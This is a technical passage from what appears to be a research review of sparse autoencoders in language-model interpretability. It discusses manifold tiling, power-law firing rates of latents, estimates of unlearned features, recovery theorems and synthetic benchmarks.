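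A likely reason is that a latent's encoder cannot distinguish a strong point in a slightly different direction from a weaker point in the right one. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.9. If all points have length 1, it fires on those within 26 degrees of its direction. If lengths vary, the latent no longer picks out a patch of the manifold, because it fires on points of length 2 up to 63 degrees away and never fires on points of length 0.5.

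Michaud, Gorton and McGrath consider varying strength more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against a serious tiling problem. Latents that crowd onto a manifold should have nearly parallel directions, so they also looked for such latents in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, but didn't find a large share of them. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary they examined more closely, which had 262,000 latents, the neighbour was dead in every case. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters.

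This check works best for manifolds with few dimensions, because more dimensions leave room for many latents that are far apart. In eight dimensions, for example, 240 directions can fit without any two having a cosine similarity above 0.5. A search for near-duplicates would miss the tiling of such a manifold.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They trained five types of SAE on a layer of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and examined manifolds for concepts such as dates, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation vector along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these manifolds.

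For each manifold, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time and measured how much of the variation the group explained. The explained variation kept increasing well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. Some excess is expected because latents fire only positively, so a full set of axes needs two latents per dimension. But many latents also covered only part of a manifold. On the manifold for years, some fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. On the manifold for weekdays, different latents responded most strongly to different days.

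These results count against the reassuring idea that a dictionary represents every manifold with a small, fixed set of axes. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of tiling and shared axes, spread over more latents than necessary, which they call dilution. In their artificial data, small groups of latents covered the manifolds best when about four latents were active per input. However, the experiments on Llama don't give a value of $\tau$. Measuring it would require training a series of increasingly wide dictionaries and counting how many latents each one uses for the same manifold.

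Tiling also makes it less clear what it means for a dictionary to cover a concept. If we judge latents by their descriptions, a latent for the patch around Wednesday would count as a dedicated latent for Wednesday. A dictionary that tiles the weekday manifold would then cover seven concepts, although in the allocation model it has found only one feature.

### Size matters as well as frequency

The allocation model gives every feature the same strength, but squared error depends heavily on strength. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ and has strength $m$ whenever it is present, ignoring it adds $p\,m^2$ to the expected squared error. A feature with strength 10 that occurs once in 100,000 tokens therefore adds as much error as one with strength 1 that occurs once in 1,000.

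An L1 penalty makes weak features even less worthwhile. With a latent firing at strength $f$, the loss on the feature is $(m-f)^2 + \lambda f$. The best choice is $f = m - \lambda/2$, and the expected gain from having the latent is

$$p\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } m > \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ gets no latent, however common it is. The order in which stronger features get latents depends on both frequency and strength, so it follows frequency only among features of similar strength. If two concepts differ in strength by a factor of 3, the frequencies at which they get a latent differ by a factor of about 9. This could partly explain why the measured threshold for Sonnet is a gradual S-curve rather than the sharp cut-off that the simple model predicts.

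In the extreme case, an SAE could ignore rare features and use its latents for the directions with the most variance. Gao and colleagues looked for this in SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. With 512 active latents per token, and to some extent with 256, the SAEs learned many latents that fired often. Explanations of those latents were noticeably less useful.

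Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much a single large direction can distort a dictionary. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at certain token positions, often regardless of the text. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, one direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. When they trained TopK SAEs on these layers, each SAE used 38 to 106 latents, about 1% of its alive latents, to reconstruct that direction.

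A single latent could have reconstructed the direction. But TopK limits how many latents fire, not how strongly, so several latents that point partly along the direction can reconstruct it just as well if their other components cancel out. Different training runs used different sets of latents to do this. In GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty raised the share of the 50 most important latents that matched between runs from 6% to 95%, but it also raised the number of latents pointing partly along the direction from 65 to 1,307.

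The large direction also hides how badly a dictionary reconstructs everything else. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the large direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan then removed the direction before training and added it back to the output. With the same number of active latents, this lowered the error on the remaining variance by 34% for Qwen, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested.

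## Do the firing rates of latents follow a power law?

How a dictionary divides its latents among features depends on the frequency exponent $s$. Nobody can measure $s$ for features directly, so researchers have measured how often latents fire instead. In language models, these firing frequencies roughly follow a power law over part of their range. The published slopes correspond to values of $s$ between 0.57 and 1.2.

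### Drawing and fitting the curve

To draw a rank-frequency curve, researchers run text through the model and the SAE, count the share of tokens on which each latent fires, and sort the latents from most to least active. They then plot frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. If $p(i) = C\,i^{-s}$, then

$$\log p(i) = \log C - s \log i$$

so a power law appears as a straight line with slope $-s$. Fitting a line by least squares gives an estimate of $s$ and an $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains.

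A high $R^2$ is weak evidence of a power law, because sorting the latents by frequency guarantees that the curve falls. Suppose the natural logarithms of the firing frequencies of 16,384 latents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. No part of the sorted curve is a power law, since its slope on log-log axes steepens from about −0.35 at rank 100 to −1.6 at rank 10,000. A line fitted to those ranks still has an $R^2$ of 0.96, and its slope of −0.69 looks like a reasonable exponent.

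The range of ranks included in the fit also affects the result. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, 85% of the points lie beyond rank 10,000, so an ordinary regression mostly fits the tail, even though the tail covers only 17% of the logarithmic axis.

Neuroscientists have had similar problems with patterns of activity across groups of neurons. *The Structured 'Low Temperature' Phase of the Retinal Population Code* (2016) reports slopes of −0.96 and −1.11 for patterns in the retina, but a clear power law only between ranks of about 200 and 1,000, which leaves the slope quite uncertain. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) derives Zipf's law for whole patterns of activity under fairly mild conditions, whenever a hidden variable influences the data. That result does not carry over directly to the firing rates of single latents, but it suggests that even a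 convincing power law may not reveal much about its cause.

### Measurements on language models

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted SAEs that OpenAI had released with a slightly more flexible curve:

$$p(i) \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{s}}$$

For activation vectors the size of GPT-2 Small's, the exponent $s$ was about 1.0 and the offset $\beta$ was about 6.8. The offset flattens the top of the curve: the second most active latent fires 89% as often as the first, whereas without the offset it would fire half as often. Beyond rank 100, the offset makes little difference. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired considerably less often than the curve predicts.

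*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) proposes a "dictionary power law hypothesis", that the importance of a dictionary's latents follows a power law. Peter and Søgaard trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B and counted firings on 100,000 new tokens. The exponents for firing frequency were between 1.00 and 1.20, with slightly lower values for larger dictionaries. These exponents describe the middle of the curve, and the frequencies drop sharply in the tail. The $R^2$ was only 0.87 to 0.89, which is low for a sorted curve. The regression probably included some of the tail, which would make the exponents too high.

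The firing frequencies of the most active latents in these dictionaries cannot be strictly proportional to $1/i$. The largest dictionary uses 256 latents per token, so its firing frequencies must add up to 256. Under a strict law with $s = 1$, the most active latent would fire 22 times per token, but a latent can fire at most once per token. Under the same law, the least active latent would fire about 33 times in 100,000 tokens, so the small sample does not explain the drop in the tail.

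Peter and Søgaard's hypothesis also covers the average squared firing strength, which had exponents of 1.03 to 1.27 but fit a power law less well than the firing rates did. They wanted to shrink a dictionary by keeping only its most important latents. Choosing latents by squared strength preserved the reconstruction better than choosing them by frequency, as one would expect if strong features contribute more to the error.

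Michaud and colleagues found much shallower slopes in Gemma Scope. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They conclude that, if latents and features matched one to one, $\alpha$ would be about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define $\alpha$ by $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$ and the correct conversion is

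$$s = 1 + \alpha = 0.57 \text{ to } 0.74, \qquad \alpha = -0.43 \text{ to } -0.26$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 would require slopes of −1.5 to −1.7. The appendix seems to treat the slope itself as $-\alpha$, and no corrected version appears to exist.

The mistake does not affect the paper's derivations or experiments, but it reverses what the measurement implies. Tiling could easily dominate a dictionary if $\alpha$ were 0.5, but it cannot if $\alpha$ is negative, so the measured slopes, taken at face value, are more reassuring than the paper suggests.

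### Retrieval models and images

These curves have practical importance for search. BM25, a word-matching formula, works well partly because word frequencies are roughly Zipfian. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to latents instead of words. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on text-retrieval models and treated each latent as a vocabulary item. On MS MARCO, a large collection of passages, the latents' frequencies were roughly Zipfian, with a group of very common latents at the top followed by a curve less steep than that of natural words. They did not fit an exponent, but $s$ is about 1 for common words, so the shallower curve suggests a value below 1. The terms produced by SPLADE, a model trained to assign weights to vocabulary words, had no such dominant group at the top, so not every sparse code produces a Zipf-like curve.

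For images, *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) reports exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 across seven collections, including birds, cars and food. It measures firing rate as the share of images, not tokens, on which a latent fires. In a collection of only cars, most latents probably have little to respond to, which would steepen the curve. The wide spread suggests that the exponent depends on both the dictionary and the dataset.

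| Dictionaries | Unit counted | $s$ | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's SAEs, GPT-2-sized vectors | Tokens | About 1.0 | $R^2$ 0.996, ranks 100–20,000 |
| TopK SAEs, Gemma 2 2B | Tokens | 1.00–1.20 | $R^2$ 0.87–0.89, sharp drop in tail |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | Tokens | 0.74 | Ranks 100–10,000 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | Tokens | 0.57 | Ranks 100–10,000 |
| SAEs for text retrieval | Passages | No fit, less steep than words | Very common group at top |
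| SAEs for image retrieval | Images | 1.20–2.32 | $R^2$ 0.92–0.97 |

Nobody appears to have published a fitted exponent for the newer public collections of language-model SAEs. The existing measurements differ in model, layer, activation function and amount of training, so there is no way to tell which difference accounts for the gap between 0.57 and 1.20.

### Why latents can have a different exponent from features

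Several things can flatten the curve. If a feature present on 1% of tokens splits into ten latents that share its occurrences equally, the dictionary has ten latents at 0.1% and none at 1%. Absorption also lowers the highest frequencies, since a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one fires instead. The lowest frequencies rise when a latent covers several rare features. If it covers five unrelated features, each present once in a million tokens, it fires once in 200,000. False positives also raise the lowest frequencies. If a latent's feature occurs once in a million tokens but the latent also fires by mistake once in 100,000, it fires 11 times as often as the feature occurs.

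Poor training has the opposite effect. Ayonrinde suggests that a latent in the tail gets fewer updates because it rarely fires, so it becomes less useful and fires even less, until it dies. He calls a latent "dying" if it is among the least active 25% and fires less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts. He adds a loss term that trains these latents on whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. This assumes that the power law should hold in the tail. If the frequencies of the features themselves fall faster than the curve predicts, the latents are firing as often as they should and don't need the extra training.

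The rule that decides which latents fire can also shape the curve. TopK fires the same number of latents on every token, which removes some firings on tokens with many features and adds some on tokens with few. In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice design, the researcher uses a Zipf curve to set in advance how many tokens in a batch each latent will fire on, so the firing rates follow a power law by design. These SAEs had essentially no dead latents and reconstructed GPT-2's activation vectors better than TopK SAEs of equal sparsity, so an SAE can reconstruct well even when the training text did not determine its firing rates.

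The measured curves suggest that heavy tiling throughout the dictionary is unlikely, although a few manifolds could still use many latents each. If each point on a manifold activates about one latent, a feature's latents each fire with frequency $p_i/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it. In the allocation model with $s = 1.5$ and heavy tiling ($\tau = 0.05$), latents for the 10,000th feature would fire about half as often as those for the first. In Gemma Scope, the measured slopes correspond to firing rates that fall by a factor of 14 to 30 between ranks 100 and 10,000 alone.

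Researchers sometimes treat these curves as if they described features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Ayonrinde's work, among other sources, to justify giving their artificial features power-law frequencies by default. Their exponent is 0.5, half of Ayonrinde's.

### What the threshold for Sonnet implies

The threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured gives a separate estimate of $s$, from counts of concepts in text rather than firing rates. If each covered feature takes one latent, the threshold falls as $N^{-s}$, where $N$ is the number of alive latents, so $s = 1$ if the rescaled curves overlap exactly.

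The curves overlapped only approximately, so $s$ could have other values. The largest dictionary had about 12 times as many alive latents as the smallest, so their rescaled curves would differ by a factor of $12^{0.26}$, or about 2, if $s = 0.74$, and by a factor of about 3 if $s = 0.57$. The larger gap would be harder to miss than a factor of 2, which might pass for an approximate overlap.

The height of the threshold provides a rough check. Suppose the 12-millionth feature occurs once in 12 million tokens and the most common one is about as frequent as "the", which makes up 7% of the Brown Corpus. The average exponent between them is

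$$s = \frac{\ln(0.07 \times 12{,}000{,}000)}{\ln(12{,}000{,}000)} \approx 0.84$$

If the most common feature were present on every token, $s$ would be 1. A higher average exponent is impossible on these assumptions, because the most common feature would have to occur more than once per token. So values between about 0.8 and 1 fit Sonnet best, provided that its dictionaries cover features in order.

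The firing rates of latents can differ greatly from the frequencies of features. With $s = 1$, the frequencies of all 12 million features add up to about 17 per token, and with $s = 0.84$ to about 6. If the dictionary's L0 is 200, its latents fire at least 12 times as often in total as these features occur. Some of those firings must come from latents responding to text that is only related to their features, from several latents responding to one feature, or from features that are much more common than the curve allows.

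### How many features are missing?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn roughly estimate that Claude has at least 1.3 billion features, 100 times the 13 million that they say the largest Sonnet dictionary resolved. That dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covers small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. Olah and Jermyn call the missing features "dark matter", since researchers can see their influence but not the features themselves.

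The argument assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each place it knows, rather than representing some places as combinations of more general features. It also extrapolates from one city to everything the model knows, so the estimate is more an illustration than a measurement. Peng and colleagues likewise treat the total as unknown and probably very large.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" differently, to mean the variance in activation vectors that an SAE fails to explain. They fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation vector, and called the part it missed nonlinear error. In middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries got wider at the same L0, while the linear error shrank. They attribute the decrease to features that only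 larger dictionaries learn. Extrapolating the trend, they expect some linear error to remain at any width. On this account, missing features cause only part of the unexplained variance, and adding latents would not remove the rest.

An SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, versus 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. This is consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer unlearned features, but the difference is small. Engels and colleagues also tested the method on artificial vectors. It separated the types of error well when they built the vectors from a real dictionary's latents, but not when they used 100,000 random directions with power-law frequencies. How well the method works may therefore depend on structure in the activation vectors that nobody has fully described.

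Calculating either kind of dark matter from the other requires a value for $s$. The table uses Olah and Jermyn's totals and assumes that the dictionary covers the 13 million most common of 1.3 billion features, the last of which occurs once in 13 million tokens.

| $s$ | Frequency of the rarest feature | Share of all feature occurrences missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.57 | Once in 180 million tokens | 86% |
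| 0.74 | Once in 390 million tokens | 70% |
| 1 | Once in 1.3 billion tokens | 21% |
| 1.2 | Once in 3.3 billion tokens | 2% |

The dictionary misses 99% of the features in every row. With $s = 1.2$, those features hardly ever occur, so missing them would barely affect the reconstruction error if they are about as strong as the others. The dictionary would miss most of the feature activity in the model with $s = 0.57$.

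The exponent $s$ matters just as much for someone who wants to recover every feature down to a given frequency. Reaching features that occur once in 1.3 billion tokens would take 1.3 billion latents if $s$ is 1, but 42 billion if $s$ is 0.57, even if no latents were wasted.

All of these figures come from extending a power law far beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Olah and Jermyn suggest that models might have features for individual memorized passages, which could be extremely numerous and need not follow the same curve as features for places or people. They think features below some frequency may be impossible to resolve without much more efficient methods.

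## When the true features are known, which ones are recovered?

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features. They can still study recovery by making assumptions about the features and proving which ones an SAE must recover, or by training SAEs on artificial activation vectors built from known features and checking which ones the SAEs recover.

### A guarantee for the most prevalent features

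Peng and colleagues proved a theorem, the recovery principle, according to which an SAE with too few latents still recovers the most prevalent features in its training data. They assume the following:

- Every activation vector is an exact sum of feature directions with positive strengths, and exactly $K$ features are active in each vector.
- No combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. Two different sets of $K$ features therefore cannot produce the same vector.
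- No feature always accompanies another. Whenever one is present, any other is absent with at least some fixed probability.
- The strengths of the active features vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no combination of strengths much more likely than another.
- The SAE also uses at most $K$ latents per vector, its directions don't cancel out either, and its squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its width.

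The third assumption is hard to avoid, since no method could separate two features that always occur together.

Rank the features by prevalence, let $p_i$ be the share of vectors in which feature $i$ is active, and let $N$ be the number of latents. The SAE recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(N), \qquad T(N) = \sum_{j>N} p_j$$

So a feature has to be $C$ times as common as all the features beyond the $N$-th combined. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature, and some latent fires on nearly the same inputs, as measured by F1. A stricter standard for "nearly" requires a larger $C$, but $C$ does not depend on the width or on the total number of features.

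Because the SAE's error is low, it must reconstruct most mixtures of a set of $K$ features well if that set occurs often enough. It could use different latents for different mixtures, and with 4,096 latents and $K = 8$ there are about $2 \times 10^{24}$ possible sets. But because the directions don't cancel out, the best set of latents changes little between nearby vectors. Peng and colleagues use this to find a region of mixtures in which the SAE uses a single set of $K$ latents. Those latents must span nearly the same space as the $K$ features. To isolate one feature, they compare sets of features that have only that feature in common, since the matching sets of latents must share its direction. They also provide a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

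An analogy gives some intuition for why the SAE would not learn features that differ from the true ones. Suppose someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and has to describe scenes with a small vocabulary. Using one word for the pair shortens the description of that scene. But describing a tree alone then takes two words, one for the pair and one for "no pavement". The vocabulary is no smaller than one with separate words for "tree" and "pavement", and the description of the lone tree is longer.

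The guarantee is weak in numbers. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent $s > 1$, the condition becomes

$$i \le \left(\frac{s-1}{C}\right)^{1/s} N^{\,1-1/s}$$

With $s = 1.5$ and $N = 4{,}096$, the second factor is $4{,}096^{1/3} = 16$, so the theorem covers on the order of 16 features. The first factor lowers this to about 10 if $C = 1$ and to 2 if $C = 10$. Doubling the number of guaranteed features requires eight times as many latents.

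Researchers have measured exponents between 0.57 and 1.2 from firing rates, and for these the theorem guarantees almost nothing. At $s = 1.2$, the second factor is only 4. At $s = 1$, if there are ten times as many features as latents, the features beyond the $N$-th are together 2.3 times as common as the most common feature, so no feature qualifies unless $C$ is well below 1.

One reason for the weakness is that the theorem must cover every dictionary with a reasonably low error. Suppose the lowest possible error is about $T(N)$ and the SAE is allowed twice that. The SAE could then get some feature completely wrong and stay within the limit, as long as that feature is rarer than the whole tail combined. The allocation model of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath gives each of the $N$ most common features a latent because it assumes that training finds the best allocation and that directions don't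 overlap.

In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues drew 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, activated eight per vector with power-law weights, and trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on about a billion vectors each. They measured recovery as the largest $n$ for which an SAE had recovered at least 90% of the $n$ top-ranked features. With $s = 1.6$, between 94% and 96% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a counterpart with similar firings in every larger one. It would be surprising if so many matching latents were all wrong, though agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that they recovered the true features.

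The number of latents allowed per vector, $k$, also mattered. The theorem requires $k = K$, and Peng and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 32 on vectors with eight features. Moderate errors in $k$ did little harm. When $k$ was much too low, latents often kept the same directions from one dictionary to another but no longer fired on the same inputs. This makes sense because an SAE limited to two latents for eight features must leave most of the relevant latents inactive.

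A second theorem allows one kind of strict dependence, in which a parent feature is present whenever one of its two children is. The condition is the same except that it counts families of three features, so $N$ latents count as $N/3$. It guarantees that latents fire on the right inputs, but not that they have the right directions. If child $c$ occurs only with parent $a$, then for any positive $\mu$

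$$z_a\mathbf{a} + z_c\mathbf{c} = (z_a + \mu z_c)\,\mathbf{a} + z_c\,(\mathbf{c} - \mu\mathbf{a})$$

where $z_a$ and $z_c$ are the strengths. Both sides describe the same vector with two latents that fire on the same inputs, so the data cannot determine which direction belongs to the child.

### Good reconstruction with most features missing

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery under more crowded conditions. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so each had a cosine of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour. Each vector had an average of 20 active features. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data, so a wrong dictionary size or sparsity level could not explain a failure to recover features.

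In the main test, the features' frequencies ranged from 6 in 100 vectors to 3 in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which also trains nested parts of the dictionary) recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the more frequent ones.

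The missing features matter less for reconstruction than you would expect from their number. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for 98.6%. If each SAE recovered features strictly from most to least common, TopK would have covered almost all occurrences and the other designs only about half. But the explained variance was the same, so the other designs must have been reconstructing many features with latents that matched none of them.

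Rarity cannot be the only reason for the failures. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200. BatchTopK did better when the frequencies were unequal. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its fixed limit on the number of active features in each vector leaves less room for alternative solutions. Crowding alone did not make the task impossible, since TopK recovered nearly every feature from equally crowded directions.

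These frequencies do not follow Zipf's law. The rank-frequency curve steepens from a slope of about −0.3 at rank 100 to −3 at rank 1,000, so its tail is much thinner than a power law's. The percentages would probably be different for frequencies like those in text.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be closer to a language model. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per vector. The most common feature is active in 40% of vectors and the rarest in 1 in 2,000, with frequencies following a Zipf-like curve with $s = 0.5$. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and never at the same time as a sibling. For example, "dog" and "bird" might be siblings, since a single animal can't be both. There are also weak correlations between randomly chosen features.

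Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the directions are about as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Crowding depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features, because the typical cosine between nearest neighbours grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

Among SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on 200 million vectors, the best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The vectors therefore contained enough information to detect common features almost perfectly, but the SAEs did not extract all of it.

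Reconstruction was again a poor guide to recovery. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects latents one at a time, each chosen to best fit what is still unexplained. It had the highest explained variance of all the designs but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, its explained variance rose and its recovery fell. It seems to have used the accidental overlaps between directions to fit the vectors better.

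The benchmark is more informative about crowding and hierarchy than about rarity, because even its rarest features appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million training vectors, or about once in 2,000. By comparison, a concept near the threshold for the largest Sonnet dictionary occurs once in 12 million tokens.

### Too few latents or too few examples

An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot have one for each of 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch on purpose because they expect SAEs for language models always to have fewer latents than the model has features. The mismatch also affects the features that do get latents. An SAE with too few latents can lower its squared error by mixing correlated features into one latent, so recovery can fall among common features too.

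Giving the SAE enough latents removes this cause, but not a shortage of examples. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to control for both in *Beyond SAEs*. They generated a million 768-dimensional vectors with an average of 60 active features each, and trained each SAE on them five times over. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features. The table gives the average cosine between the true directions and the latents' directions after one-to-one matching.

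| Frequency exponent $s$ | ReLU, 3,072 features | ReLU, 12,288 features | TopK, 3,072 features | TopK, 12,288 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (all equal) | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

With 12,288 random latents, a feature's closest match would have a cosine of about 0.14, so the lowest scores are close to chance.

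With 3,072 features, recovery falls as the frequencies become more unequal, as expected if rare features are harder to learn. But with 12,288 features, TopK recovers twice as much at $s = 1$ as with equal frequencies. BatchTopK showed the same pattern in Korznikov and colleagues' data. A likely explanation is that when an SAE cannot learn every feature, unequal frequencies make some features stand out, while equal frequencies do not.

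A shortage of examples does not explain the low scores. When the frequencies were equal, each of the 12,288 features appeared in about 4,900 of the million vectors. At $s = 1$, the rarest appeared in about 490. Another method recovered nearly all the features from the same vectors in every setting.

That method, ConSDL, is a form of sparse coding. It has no encoder. For each vector, it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the firing strengths $\mathbf{f} \ge 0$ that minimize

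$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{x} - D\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the columns of $D$ are the latents' directions. The penalty makes the strengths too small, so ConSDL keeps the set of active latents and fits their strengths again without it. It then updates the directions, with an extra penalty on latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

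Choi and colleagues also checked whether better firing strengths alone would be enough. They froze the directions of trained SAEs and replaced the encoder with a search like ConSDL's. With 3,072 equally common features, the correlation between the ReLU SAE's firing strengths and the true ones rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. A better search cannot help much when the directions are wrong, so the improvement has to happen during training.

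TopK's result here is hard to reconcile with its 99.9% recovery in the equal-frequency test by Korznikov and colleagues. The tests differ in the number of dimensions, the number of active features and the training details, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, TopK does not consistently recover features well.

### Slow learning of rare directions

A feature can have a spare latent and thousands of examples and still be missing because training stopped too soon. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, work out how much slower rare features are. Suppose a latent already fires on the right inputs, a share $p$ of the total, but its direction $\mathbf{d}$ is still some distance from the best direction $\mathbf{d}^*$. The inputs on which it doesn't fire contribute nothing to its gradient, so on average

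$$\frac{d\mathbf{d}}{dt} = -\eta\,p\,(\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{d}^*)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error shrinks as $e^{-\eta p t}$, so learning takes a time proportional to $1/p$, as it does for quanta under plain gradient descent.

For $N$ latents whose frequencies follow a power law, the slowest direction takes at least $N^s$ times as long to learn as the fastest. Most SAEs are trained with the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight and lowers this bound to $N^{s/2}$. With 16,384 latents and $s = 1$, the bound falls from 16,384 to 128, so Adam reduces the problem but does not remove it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured a learning time of $p^{-0.81}$ with Adam on artificial tasks, which lies between the $p^{-1}$ and $p^{-1/2}$ scalings that correspond to the two bounds.

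Natural-gradient training measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities the model assigns to data, rather than by how much it changes the weights. For an isolated latent, this divides the gradient by the frequency $p$, so the error shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$ whatever the value of $p$. The proof treats the firings as fixed and assumes that the model's expected rates of latents firing, alone and together, match the data exactly. Early in real training, a latent for a rare feature may not fire on the right inputs, and then larger steps would move it toward the wrong solution.

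Vafaii and colleagues built this rule into a method called BeFOND and tested it on a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 features and 16,384 latents. BeFOND scored higher than all the SAEs they compared on F1 for the rarest quarter of the features, on F1 for all features, and on the match between learned and true directions.

Comparing versions of BeFOND gives more direct evidence about speed. With natural gradients, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates. The versions that learned the dictionary with ordinary gradients had not reached that score after 100,000 updates. They had plenty of examples by then, since even the rarest features would have appeared roughly 100,000 times in the about 200 million vectors they had processed.

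The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rule, because Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately. It also uses ordinary gradient descent, which is a weaker baseline than Adam. An F1 of 0.28 is low in absolute terms, and BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

### Features that are hard to tell apart

A sparse autoencoder can also miss a feature because the evidence for it is ambiguous. When feature directions overlap, a high reading along one may come from another feature. Vafaii and colleagues give the example of a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so, even though the lawn looks the same. An ordinary encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the inputs. They prove that no function of one such sum can give the correct probability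 for a feature that overlaps with another, unless the two directions are parallel. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK, which keeps only the highest latents on each vector. This difference may partly explain why TopK recovered features better in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

BeFOND infers which latents are active over several steps, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. To measure the effect of this suppression, Vafaii and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions while keeping the number and frequencies of the features fixed. When they reduced the dimensions from 768 to 256, the average matched cosine fell from about 0.73 to 0.49 for BatchTopK and from 0.74 to 0.56 for JumpReLU. At 256 dimensions, BeFOND scored 0.69 with the suppression and 0.28 without it.

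Matching Pursuit also infers latents in several steps but recovered features poorly, so using several steps is not enough for good recovery. This may be partly because Matching Pursuit never removes a latent it has selected, while BeFOND and ConSDL keep revising all their firing strengths together.

Crowding affects both common and rare features, but it probably affects rare ones more because, as in the toy models, a common neighbour can cause more false readings than the rare feature causes true ones. None of these experiments varies frequency and overlap separately for individual features, so the size of this effect is unknown.

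### From artificial data to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound. SAEs are designed for vectors that are sums of fixed directions, so a design that fails on such vectors is unlikely to work on a real model, where that assumption may be false. The SAEs fail even on the benchmark's artificial data, which is linear in this sense by construction, although people often blame SAEs' failures on language models' representations not being linear. SynthSAEBench also reproduces several patterns from real models: BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, Matryoshka SAEs find better latents despite worse reconstruction, and supervised classifiers beat every SAE.

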